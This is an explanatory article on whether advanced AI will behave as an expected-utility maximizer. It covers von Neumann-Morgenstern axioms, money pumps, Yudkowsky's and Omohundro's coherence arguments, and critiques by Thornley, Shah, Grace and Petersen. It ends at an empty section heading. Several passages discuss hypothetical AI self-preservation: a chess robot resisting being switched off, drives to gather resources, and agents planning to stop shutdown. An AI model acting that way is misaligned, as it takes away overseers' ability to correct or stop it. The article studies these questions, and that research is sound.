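# Bounded rationality and the debate over whether advanced AI will be an expected-utility maximizer

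## What is an expected-utility maximizer, and why expect advanced AI to become one?

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability and valued according to the agent's own preferences. Economists built much of their theory of choice on such agents in the twentieth century. Since about 2007, the idea has also been central to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that AI systems of any initial design will behave more like expected-utility maximizers as they grow more capable, because any other agent needlessly gives up things it wants. If they are right, people can predict something about very advanced AI before anyone builds it. Critics answer that the mathematics does not support the claim, that no predictions follow from it even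 if it is true, or that real machines have too little computing power to behave this way.

Expected utility theory began as advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, philosophers treat it as an account of how people should choose, while classical economists often used it to describe how people do choose. Omohundro and Yudkowsky use the theory in an unusual way: they try to predict how advanced AI will choose from what happens to agents that ignore the theory's advice.

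### Utilities, lotteries and four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that, for a driver heading to the airport, arriving early has utility 10, arriving just on time has utility 8, and missing the flight has utility 0. The freeway offers a 60% chance of arriving early and a 40% chance of a jam and a missed flight, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The back roads are certain to get the driver there just on time, so their expected utility is 8. An expected-utility maximizer takes the back roads because their expected utility is higher. Doubling every utility and adding 5 would change the two routes' scores to 17 and 21 but leave the choice the same, because only the relative spacing of the utilities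 matters.

It may seem arbitrary to attach numbers to a person's wishes at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the numbers can come out of something less suspicious, namely the agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem has four conditions, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, sets out along these lines:

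- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and some third lottery to a coin flip between B and that same third lottery. The same goes for any other odds that leave A and B some chance.
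- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. An agent that ranked one good infinitely far above another would break this rule.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with the doubled numbers above.

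The proof constructs the utility function by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For any outcome in between, continuity ensures that there is a lottery over the best and worst outcomes that the agent likes exactly as much. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. So if the driver is indifferent between arriving just on time and a gamble with an 80% chance of arriving early and a 20% chance of missing the flight, arriving just on time has utility 0.8. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a gamble with its matching lottery, which reduces any gamble, however complicated, to a single chance of getting the best outcome. The agent prefers whichever gamble gives the higher chance.

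An agent is representable as an expected-utility maximizer if its preferences match the ranking by expected utility for some utility function, even if it never calculates expected utilities. The driver may take the back roads out of habit and still be representable this way, as long as the driver's other choices fit the same utility function. A program can also store utilities and probabilities and multiply them, but with such erratic estimates that its choices, taken together, fit no utility function. The arguments about advanced AI mostly concern representability, and much confusion comes from reading them as claims about what goes on inside the machine.

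Herbert Simon thought this a poor model of any real chooser. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* reported "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. It proposed a simpler procedure, later called satisficing: set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. For example, a house seller might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer at or above that price. Computing the best possible threshold would require almost complete knowledge of the odds of every future offer, so a seller without it starts high and adjusts as offers come in. In chess, satisficing can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal lines of play when looking sixteen moves ahead in the middle of a game, but that a player searching for a clearly won position rather than the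 best move could examine fewer than 100. Simon's approach also doesn't require completeness. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common scale for them, and can require only that a job meet a separate standard on each. The name "bounded rationality" for this approach dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

### Yudkowsky's argument from self-defeat

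The case for expecting advanced AI to maximize expected utility, even though people may well satisfice, starts from what an agent loses when its choices fit no utility function. The fullest popular statement of this case is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky doesn't start from axioms, because he wants an objection to an AI's preferences that doesn't presuppose the standard formalism, which the AI has no reason to care about. He objects instead that an agent whose choices fit no utility function follows a dominated strategy, one that does worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

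His opening example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No set of scores can match these preferences, because onion's score would have to be higher than itself. That is only the textbook objection. Now suppose this person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. For one penny, the person may have pineapple instead, and pays.
2. Someone then offers onion in place of the pineapple, free of charge, and the person accepts.
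3. Someone offers mushroom in place of the onion, also free, and the person accepts again.

The person now holds the same mushroom slice as before and is a penny poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The example also works with a stronger preference than one for pineapple, or with a loss of time instead of money. Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would have avoided the loss, and the example gives no reason to favor one of them. The example is an argument only against cyclic preferences, and it applies only to an agent that judges each trade separately as it comes.

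A consistent ranking shows which options someone prefers, but not by how much. To get quantities, Yudkowsky's essay turns to trades in amounts. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, so she ends with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with. She is worse off whatever an apple is worth to her relative to an orange. Yudkowsky argues that if no set of relative values could explain a person's trades, then some rearrangement of those trades would have left the person with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

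He applies the same reasoning to a case where people resist it. In a psychology experiment from 2000, subjects read about Robert, a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old. Most were angry that he even considered the question. But if Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible with a budget of $100million, he should not pay for the transplant, which saves one life, while turning down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. That choice saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more than the reverse. To avoid every such mistake, Robert has to choose as though he put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, any price in that gap fits his choices equally well. (The fit is less exact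 when options are large and indivisible, since Robert may have to reject one with a low cost per life because its total cost exceeds his remaining budget.) This is another example of representability, but here there is a reason to expect it, because Robert's choices fit a price as a result of his avoiding wasted lives.

Yudkowsky uses a coin toss to argue that the weights an agent gives to uncertain outcomes should behave like probabilities. Suppose an agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.7, and is offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. It values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. An agent whose weights add up to only 0.9 would refuse a sure 1.1 apples for one apple, because it values them at 0.99. An agent whose weights add up to exactly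 1 makes neither mistake.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however events turn out, and the original Arbital version works through one for conditional probability. Someone sets a price of 60 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if an event Q happens, and 70 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if R happens given Q, with a refund if Q does not happen. A ticket that pays $1 if both happen should then cost 42 cents, but this person prices it at 20. An opponent who sells this person ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third gains $4 if Q does not happen and $1 if it does, whether or not R happens.

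### The Allais case and the two pennies

The hardest step is to show that an agent must combine these weights with its utilities by multiplying and adding. Yudkowsky relies here on a slightly altered version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million.

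Each choice looks sensible alone. Write u(0), u(1M) and u(5M) for the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the sure million means that

u(1M) > 0.9 × u(5M) + 0.1 × u(0).

Taking the 45% chance of $5 million means that

0.45 × u(5M) + 0.55 × u(0) > 0.5 × u(1M) + 0.5 × u(0).

Double everything in the second inequality, take u(0) away from both sides, and it becomes

0.9 × u(5M) + 0.1 × u(0) > u(1M),

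which contradicts the first. So no utility function fits both choices, however little the extra millions are worth to the person. A consistent chooser has to decide whether the additional $4 million would improve life by at least one-ninth as much as the first million did. If it would, the chance of $5 million is the right choice both times, and if not, the chance of $1 million is.

These choices violate the independence axiom. The 50% and 45% gambles are the original pair preceded by a coin flip. On heads, the person gets nothing, and on tails, the person faces the original choice. Since the coin flip affects both options equally, independence requires the same preference with or without it.

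To turn the inconsistency into a loss, Yudkowsky adds a switch that can be set to either the sure million or the 90% chance of $5 million, and starts on the sure million. Somebody will then flip a coin. On heads the person gets nothing, and on tails the person gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, the person prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, and so pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin comes up tails, the person now prefers the sure million to the 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same million and saved two cents. If the coin comes up heads, the person has still lost the first penny, so the policy loses money either way. The second payment depends on the person choosing afresh after the flip, regardless of any earlier plan.

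The common choices could be defended on the grounds that certainty is valuable, and Yudkowsky partly agrees. Knowing the outcome in advance helps people plan, but expected utility can already account for that, and nobody makes many plans in one minute. He also concedes that an agent that values feelings about its own probabilities, such as the feeling of certainty, does not fit the formalism. But he denies that this justifies the choice, because the person is giving up a good chance of another $4 million for a minute's comfort.

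Yudkowsky does not present the example of the switch and two pennies as a proof. He writes that the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result in statistics that he does not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. Arbital's companion page, *Coherence theorems*, summarizes the theorem, which assumes a set of possible worlds, a utility function on outcomes, and observations that rule out some of those worlds. Under these assumptions, every strategy that is not dominated looks like that of an agent that starts with consistent probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. Wald's theorem thus supports the probabilities but assumes the utilities. In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his own examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley later disputed that the required theorem exists. Yudkowsky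 is confident because, he argues, many separate results point to probabilities and utilities, and no rival framework has a comparable set of results supporting it.

### Omohundro's self-improving machines

The central idea is a decade older than the essay, and Yudkowsky credits Omohundro with a version of the pizza example that uses taxi rides instead of slices. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that systems able to redesign themselves converge on the kind of agent von Neumann had described. That autumn, Omohundro explained in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) why he had reworked the classical proofs. He said that nobody can assume an AI that developed in some complicated way will obey a list of axioms, so it is more persuasive to show that an agent wastes resources by breaking them. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses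 up an agent's resources (space, time, matter and usable energy) without benefit by the agent's own standards, and claimed as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro adds a reason for AI to differ from animals. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a competitor and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Evolution had never removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had never encountered a bumper. Natural selection and market competition correct only the mistakes that rivals are already exploiting. A machine that inspects its own design can look for mistakes nobody has exploited yet, and it has an incentive to repair all of them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, limits this to repairs that don't take too many resources.

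Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems, besides choosing consistently, will represent their goals as explicit utility functions and protect these from change. He also argued that they will try to preserve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. His example was a chess robot that resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off, although nobody programmed it to resist.

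### The argument in numbered steps

Two later writers have tidied the argument up. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, takes from Omohundro and Yudkowsky the claim that artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximized expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs a longer version that runs on to goal-directed behavior, meaning behavior that steers toward particular future outcomes across varied circumstances. Put together, the coherence argument goes like this:

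1. An agent that is not representable as an expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in some situations it could face.
2. Training, competition or self-modification will rid a sufficiently advanced AI of dominated strategies, or at least of those that humans could notice.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as an expected-utility maximizer, at least approximately and as far as humans can tell. (From 1 and 2.)
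4. An AI that is representable as an expected-utility maximizer will show goal-directed behavior.
5. So a sufficiently advanced AI will show goal-directed behavior, and with it, for most goals, a tendency to protect itself and gather resources. (From 3 and 4.)

Yudkowsky's essay stops at step 3. He claims only that the conclusion holds by default, barring special cases, and from a human point of view, because perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. The chess robot example belongs to steps 4 and 5.

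Step 2 concerns actual machines, and its supporters disagree about what would make an AI coherent. Omohundro's argument relies on the AI editing itself. The companion page on Arbital leaves the process open and assumes only that whatever made the AI so capable also removed its visible blunders. Levine suggests that competition may favor agents without exploitable inconsistencies, and adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, builds in an objective by scoring actions with a numerical reward, though the trained system often does not adopt that reward as its own goal. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts, lists four conditions for an inconsistency to lead an AI to reform itself. The AI must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hidden in the logical relations among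 all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must lead the AI to become consistent, rather than to conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was good. And the AI must be able to change its own preferences. Grace concludes that there is generally some pressure toward coherence, but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

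## Must an agent that avoids sure losses maximize expected utility?

The first step of the coherence argument is the claim that an agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. Supporters usually treat this claim as already mathematically proved. In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves it.

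### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish whether an agent that breaks one of their four axioms will lose money or do perfectly well. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form, except that Savage derived the agent's probabilities from its preferences, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given.

Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. A person with flawless probabilities can still have cyclic preferences about pizza.

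Yudkowsky relies most on the remaining theorem, Wald's complete class theorem. It does concern dominated strategies, but its proof assumes a utility function, which exists only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley finds a related mistake in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, which assumes that an agent without cyclic preferences can rank all its options.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that every theorem has assumptions and that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. Shah offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose that for any two situations there is a fixed sum the agent would pay to move from one to the other, and that no loop of moves extracts money from it. Then if the agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it would demand money to go from C back to A. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out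 that it rules out only cyclic preferences. Shah noted that putting a price on every move already assumes Completeness. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether anyone had made a serious error. Thornley's title may well be too strong, but the coherence argument still needs a separate reason to expect complete preferences in advanced AI.

### Preferential gaps and a pump that leaks

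Completeness requires an agent to either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that this isn't trivially true, even though an agent offered two things has to take one, because an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent. An agent that wants money is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, and adding a bill to either pot makes it prefer that pot. But someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved.

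No utility function can represent a preferential gap. The album would need the same utility as the egg and also the same utility as the egg plus a dollar, but the egg plus a dollar must have higher utility than the egg alone.

The simplest money pump against such an agent comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A is the egg, A-minus is the egg less a dollar, and B is the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A and knows that two offers are coming.

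1. At the first node, it can keep A or swap it for B. It doesn't prefer A, so it may swap.
2. At the second node, it can keep B or swap it for A-minus. It doesn't prefer B, so it may swap again.

An agent that swaps twice ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A. But it can refuse either offer without going against any of its preferences.

Thornley therefore gives the agent a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. At the second node the agent has turned down A, and A-minus is worse than A, so it keeps the album. One commenter wondered how this differs from preferring B to A-minus. It differs because an agent that never had the egg can still choose either B or A-minus.

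Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against a strict preference, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can use backward induction, which means working out its later choices first and using them to make the earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. Under the policy, it must take C, which violates a strict preference only if C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both remaining options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

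### Pumps that force the loss

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. He agrees that Chang's pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the exploiter may end up only trading an album for an egg. Gustafsson's own pumps give the agent no way to avoid exploitation, and they work on agents with foresight.

The money pump against cyclic preferences shows the method. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and holds a slice of onion. An exploiter first offers to leave in exchange for a penny. If the person refuses, the exploiter offers to swap pineapple for the onion, and if that is refused, mushroom for the onion. The person would accept the mushroom at the last offer. Knowing this, they would accept the pineapple at the second offer, because they prefer pineapple to mushroom.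 The first choice is therefore between ending up with pineapple and paying a penny to keep the onion, and the person pays because they prefer onion. They could have kept the onion for free by refusing all three offers.

The money pump against incomplete preferences requires four offers. Suppose the agent holds the egg and has no preference between the egg and the album, even if one of them comes with a couple of dollars more or less.

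1. It may pay $1 to keep the egg and end the offers.
2. If it refuses, it may pay $2 to keep the egg and end the offers.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap the egg for the album.
4. If it refuses even that, it may swap the egg for the album and pay $1 on top.

At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap, so it might choose either option. At the third, refusing could leave it with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg less $2 and the album. The agent has a gap here too and might choose either. At the first offer, refusing could leave it with the egg less $2 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So it pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free.

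This reasoning assumes that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. Thornley's policy also depends on which options the agent has already refused. An agent that has refused to pay $1 will not pay $2, and one that has refused the free album will not pay for it. The agent therefore ends up with the egg or the album without losing any money.

Gustafsson considers this escape and grants that it blocks his pump without making the agent act against its preferences. He objects that the free album is a sunk cost by the fourth offer, so it is hard to see why taking the album for a dollar would then be irrational. He may be right that rationality does not require the policy, but the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. To undermine it, Thornley needs only a policy that a capable machine could follow, and Gustafsson gives no reason why a machine could not follow this one.

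Much depends on this pump because Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity and for the usual form of Independence assume Completeness. His argument for Continuity, which he describes as almost a money-pump argument, assumes the other three axioms. Two pumps work without Completeness. One works against cyclic preferences, and the other against an agent that prefers one option to another but reverses its preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. The Allais case has this second pattern, so gaps in an agent's preferences don't protect it there.

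### Agents that cannot see what is coming

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows all the trades in advance, and real agents don't. A later commenter compared this to claiming that you can always win at chess if you know your opponent's moves. *There are no coherence theorems* already offers an answer, which is that when an agent loses because it didn't know which trades were coming, the loss shows ignorance and not necessarily a fault in its preferences.

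This works as a defense of the preferences, but it is less convincing as a reply to step 2 of the coherence argument, because a process that removes losses might do so whatever caused them. Step 2 depends on whether complete preferences would help an agent that can't see ahead. When such an agent gets a series of offers to keep something or swap it, complete preferences protect it from sure loss no better than Thornley's policy does. An agent that follows the policy and remembers what it has given up can always keep what it has, and it never ends up with something worse than it started with.

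In the commenter's harder example, an agent has turned down two things and must later choose between slightly worse versions of them, so it can't follow the policy. But an agent with complete preferences could face the same choice through the same bad luck. Incomplete preferences do require more memory, because the agent has to keep track of what it refused, while complete preferences give the same protection without any record. The commenter expects smart systems to end up with complete preferences, the simpler arrangement. This is plausible, but no theorem guarantees it.

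Yudkowsky pressed Thornley for an example of a powerful system that steers the future, cannot be viewed as an expected-utility maximizer, and does not follow dominated strategies. Otherwise, he suggested, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad example because it can be described as indifferent between everything, and so as having complete preferences. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with the preferences over A, A-minus and B described above. Another commenter thought such an agent was very close to being a maximizer. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap, but an agent can have any number of gaps, and one with many may behave quite differently.

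### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that an agent might have reason to complete its preferences even if nobody can force a loss on it. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.

In their example, Wentworth and Lorell share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, Wentworth vetoes it. If they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, Lorell vetoes it. So they can stay stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

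They can do better with a contract. With some probability, Wentworth gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and with another, Lorell gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. The contract then only shifts some chance from mushroom to pepperoni, a change both want. Wentworth and Lorell claim that any agent with a gap like the one between egg and album can gain in this way, and that only a utility maximizer has nothing left to gain.

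They list several weak points in the argument. The two friends ignore the future when judging a trade but consider it when signing the contract. The friends also need to agree on which offers are likely, and the argument is a sketch rather than a full proof.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies with a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, for agents with gaps in their preferences. At each point the agent may pick any plan it finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse than another one open to it earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens next. In place of full transitivity, the proofs require only that no preference cycle contains a strict preference. In the pizza example, friends following the rule would compare whole plans before the first offer. Both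 expect to do better under the contract than under the vetoes, so they would never settle for the vetoes.

Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent somehow picks one plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that an agent can choose a plan without having had to choose it. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water.

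Both are partly right. A utility function that ranks hay above water fits the rest of the walk that an observer of this one mule would see, but it would not predict what another mule with the same preferences does. Petersen also proves a limit on how far gaps can close when unexpected options keep turning up. If outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two within a class but none across classes, its choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

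Preference gaps are also hard to reconcile with Independence. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers a consumer who would not prefer to gain 4 units of one good and lose 2 of another, or to lose 2 of the first and gain 4 of the second. An even gamble between these changes adds one unit of each good on average, so it may seem worth taking. Yet it is odd to prefer a gamble to what you have when you prefer none of its outcomes. The paper shows that, under natural conditions on the gaps, ruling out such preferences conflicts with Independence.

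### Giving up Independence

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes dropping Independence outright. In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must obey Independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. The essay keeps the first condition and drops the second. The resulting agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice.

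This agent escapes the loss in Yudkowsky's version of the Allais case. It pays the first penny to move the switch from the sure million to the gamble on $5 million, which it preferred at the outset. After tails, it leaves the switch alone and so never pays the second penny.

The essay at first claimed that foresight alone would also protect an agent, but its author corrected this after a comment from Thornley. Suppose the switch starts on the gamble, moving it is free, and locking it costs a penny. The agent wants the gamble now but foresees that if the coin lands tails, it will move the switch to the sure million. So it pays a penny to lock the switch, even though it could have had the gamble for free by leaving the switch alone.

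Thornley also raised Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice. After tails, an agent with the common Allais preferences wants the sure million. If it sticks to the gamble, either it acts against that preference, or it has come to prefer the gamble and so abandoned the preferences that the argument was meant to defend. The essay's author replied that the agent's preferences always concern the whole course of events, including what would have happened on heads, so it has no contrary preference to override.

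That reply is consistent, and it shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without satisfying Independence. But it is more demanding than Thornley's policy. Thornley's agent uses the past to decide only when it has no preference between its current options. The resolute agent would take the sure million if simply offered the choice, but it takes the gamble when the same choice follows a coin flip that could have gone the other way.

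The essay's main example of a resolute agent, an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth, is weaker. When bets multiply wealth, this investor acts exactly like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and so obeys Independence. The author answers that the investor should ignore risk when bets add or subtract fixed sums, and that switching between these attitudes to risk violates Independence. A commenter objected that ignoring risk on a bet that could cost half your wealth is a poor way to make wealth grow.

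The essay also defends people who avoid unknown odds. For example, if an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, most people would rather bet on red than on black. But Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions people who avoid unknown odds will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free. Their argument does not need the weak assumption, made in many earlier money-pump arguments, that agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

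### Gaps as a safety measure

Thornley later proposed deliberately training AI to have preferential gaps so that it does not resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer either an earlier or a later shutdown, so it has a reason to cause or prevent one. Exact indifference would remove that reason, but the slightest improvement to either option would restore it. A preferential gap between earlier and later shutdown would survive such improvements. Petersen wrote the proofs above partly to show that an agent with such gaps could still be capable. Wentworth doubts that the gap would help, because an agent that settles on a plan when it is first turned on might plan to stop anyone from ever pressing the shutdown button.

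## If an AI can be described by a utility function, does it pursue goals?

Suppose the coherence argument succeeds as far as step 3, so that a sufficiently advanced AI can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. Step 4 is the inference that this AI will show goal-directed behavior. In 2018, Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't follow, because every possible pattern of behavior maximizes some utility function.

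### A utility function for twitching

An agent's policy is the rule that fixes its action after every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. For any policy, Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and adds up these scores over time. An agent with that policy scores 1 at every step, and no action can ever score more.

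A robot that lies on the ground and only twitches, moving its left or right arm depending on what has happened so far, can be described as an expected-utility maximizer. The utility function that describes it this way gives one point for each twitch the robot actually makes and nothing for any other movement. Yet the robot ignores the effects of its movements and does nothing to protect itself or gather resources. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". Even a robot that twitches at random can be described as an expected-utility maximizer, using a function that gives every outcome the same utility.

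The plain sum has a flaw, which a commenter on Shah's post noticed. Suppose a plank is about to fall on the robot and break it. By rolling aside, the robot would lose one point now but could collect thousands of points for later twitches. A maximizer of the plain sum would roll aside, and the actual robot just twitches. One repair is to multiply the score at step t by 1/3 to the power t. All later steps together are then worth at most

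1/3^(t+1) + 1/3^(t+2) + … = ½ × 1/3^t,

which is half the value of the present step. No number of future twitches can make up for missing this one, so the robot's actual behavior is optimal again.

Money pumps don't contradict this, because they show that someone has made a mistake only if we assume what that person cares about. The pizza eater who paid a penny to end up with the same slice might have wanted that series of swaps. Grace gives a more ordinary example, in which a traveler pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, without the airline exploiting anyone. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not limit what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, paying to return to the same snapshot is a waste, but if an outcome is a whole history, almost no payment is a waste. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI will care only about snapshots,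 and the trip to Paris suggests that people don't.

The choice between snapshots and histories also matters for step 5, which predicts that an AI will gather resources. Alex Turner proved that if we assign rewards to states of the world at random, the best policy for a farsighted agent usually steers toward positions that leave many final states within reach, which looks like seeking power. But if we instead give each complete history its own random utility, and the same actions are available at every step, then each action leaves equally many histories open, so the agent has no general reason to favor actions that preserve its options.

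Shah still thinks goal-directed AI is likely, because people will want systems that get things done for them and because training on difficult tasks may produce goal-directed ones. He also expects that an AI with an explicitly stored utility function would usually pursue goals, since a function that someone can write down is probably simple, and simple functions tend to concern outcomes. He denies only that we can infer goals from intelligence and mathematics alone, without facts about how people build AI. He points out that even Omohundro's argument about self-preservation starts from systems that already have goals.

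The same commenter replied that most policies are physically impossible. A table listing a separate action for every history would not fit in the universe, so real machines must follow compact rules, and compact rules that produce intelligent behavior may well involve goals. Shah answered that the twitching robot also follows a compact rule. He agrees that nobody would build it as an advanced AI, but that follows from what people would choose to build, not from the requirement that rules be compact.

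### Pressure from inside the agent

Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent but objects that Shah's argument is about what is possible, while a forecast about AI depends on what is probable. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it, since the agent's real preferences may be different.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for no more than the $5 membership offered. If the program wants its owner to have both a gym membership and money, it has a reason to change its behavior, no matter how well its purchases fit some other utility function, such as one that values agreeing to offers.

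Grace expects such reforms to leave an agent close to where it started. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. A fixed rate reduces waste, so the agent gets more of what it already wanted. Grace therefore thinks that pressure toward coherence is usually also pressure toward goal-directed behavior. The pressure has limits, though. She notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

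This pressure would not change some odd preferences. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change. But its owner might have a reason to change it. Someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball would not want the AI to pay $15 for one on a Tuesday.

Richard Ngo, who sides with Shah, objects that preferences read off an agent's behavior remain trivial. If "the agent prefers A" means only that it chooses A, then even the twitching robot has preferences, and its behavior can't conflict with them. Grace's reply therefore depends on preferences that exist inside the agent and help cause its behavior. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we can expect the second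 to drive off once the argument is over.

The car example shows that hidden differences can matter for later behavior, but it doesn't establish what would count as a preference inside an artificial neural network. Grace concedes that this is unclear, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways. Her argument is persuasive for an AI that we already know has something like wants, but it doesn't answer Ngo's objection for other systems.

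### Does training supply the goals?

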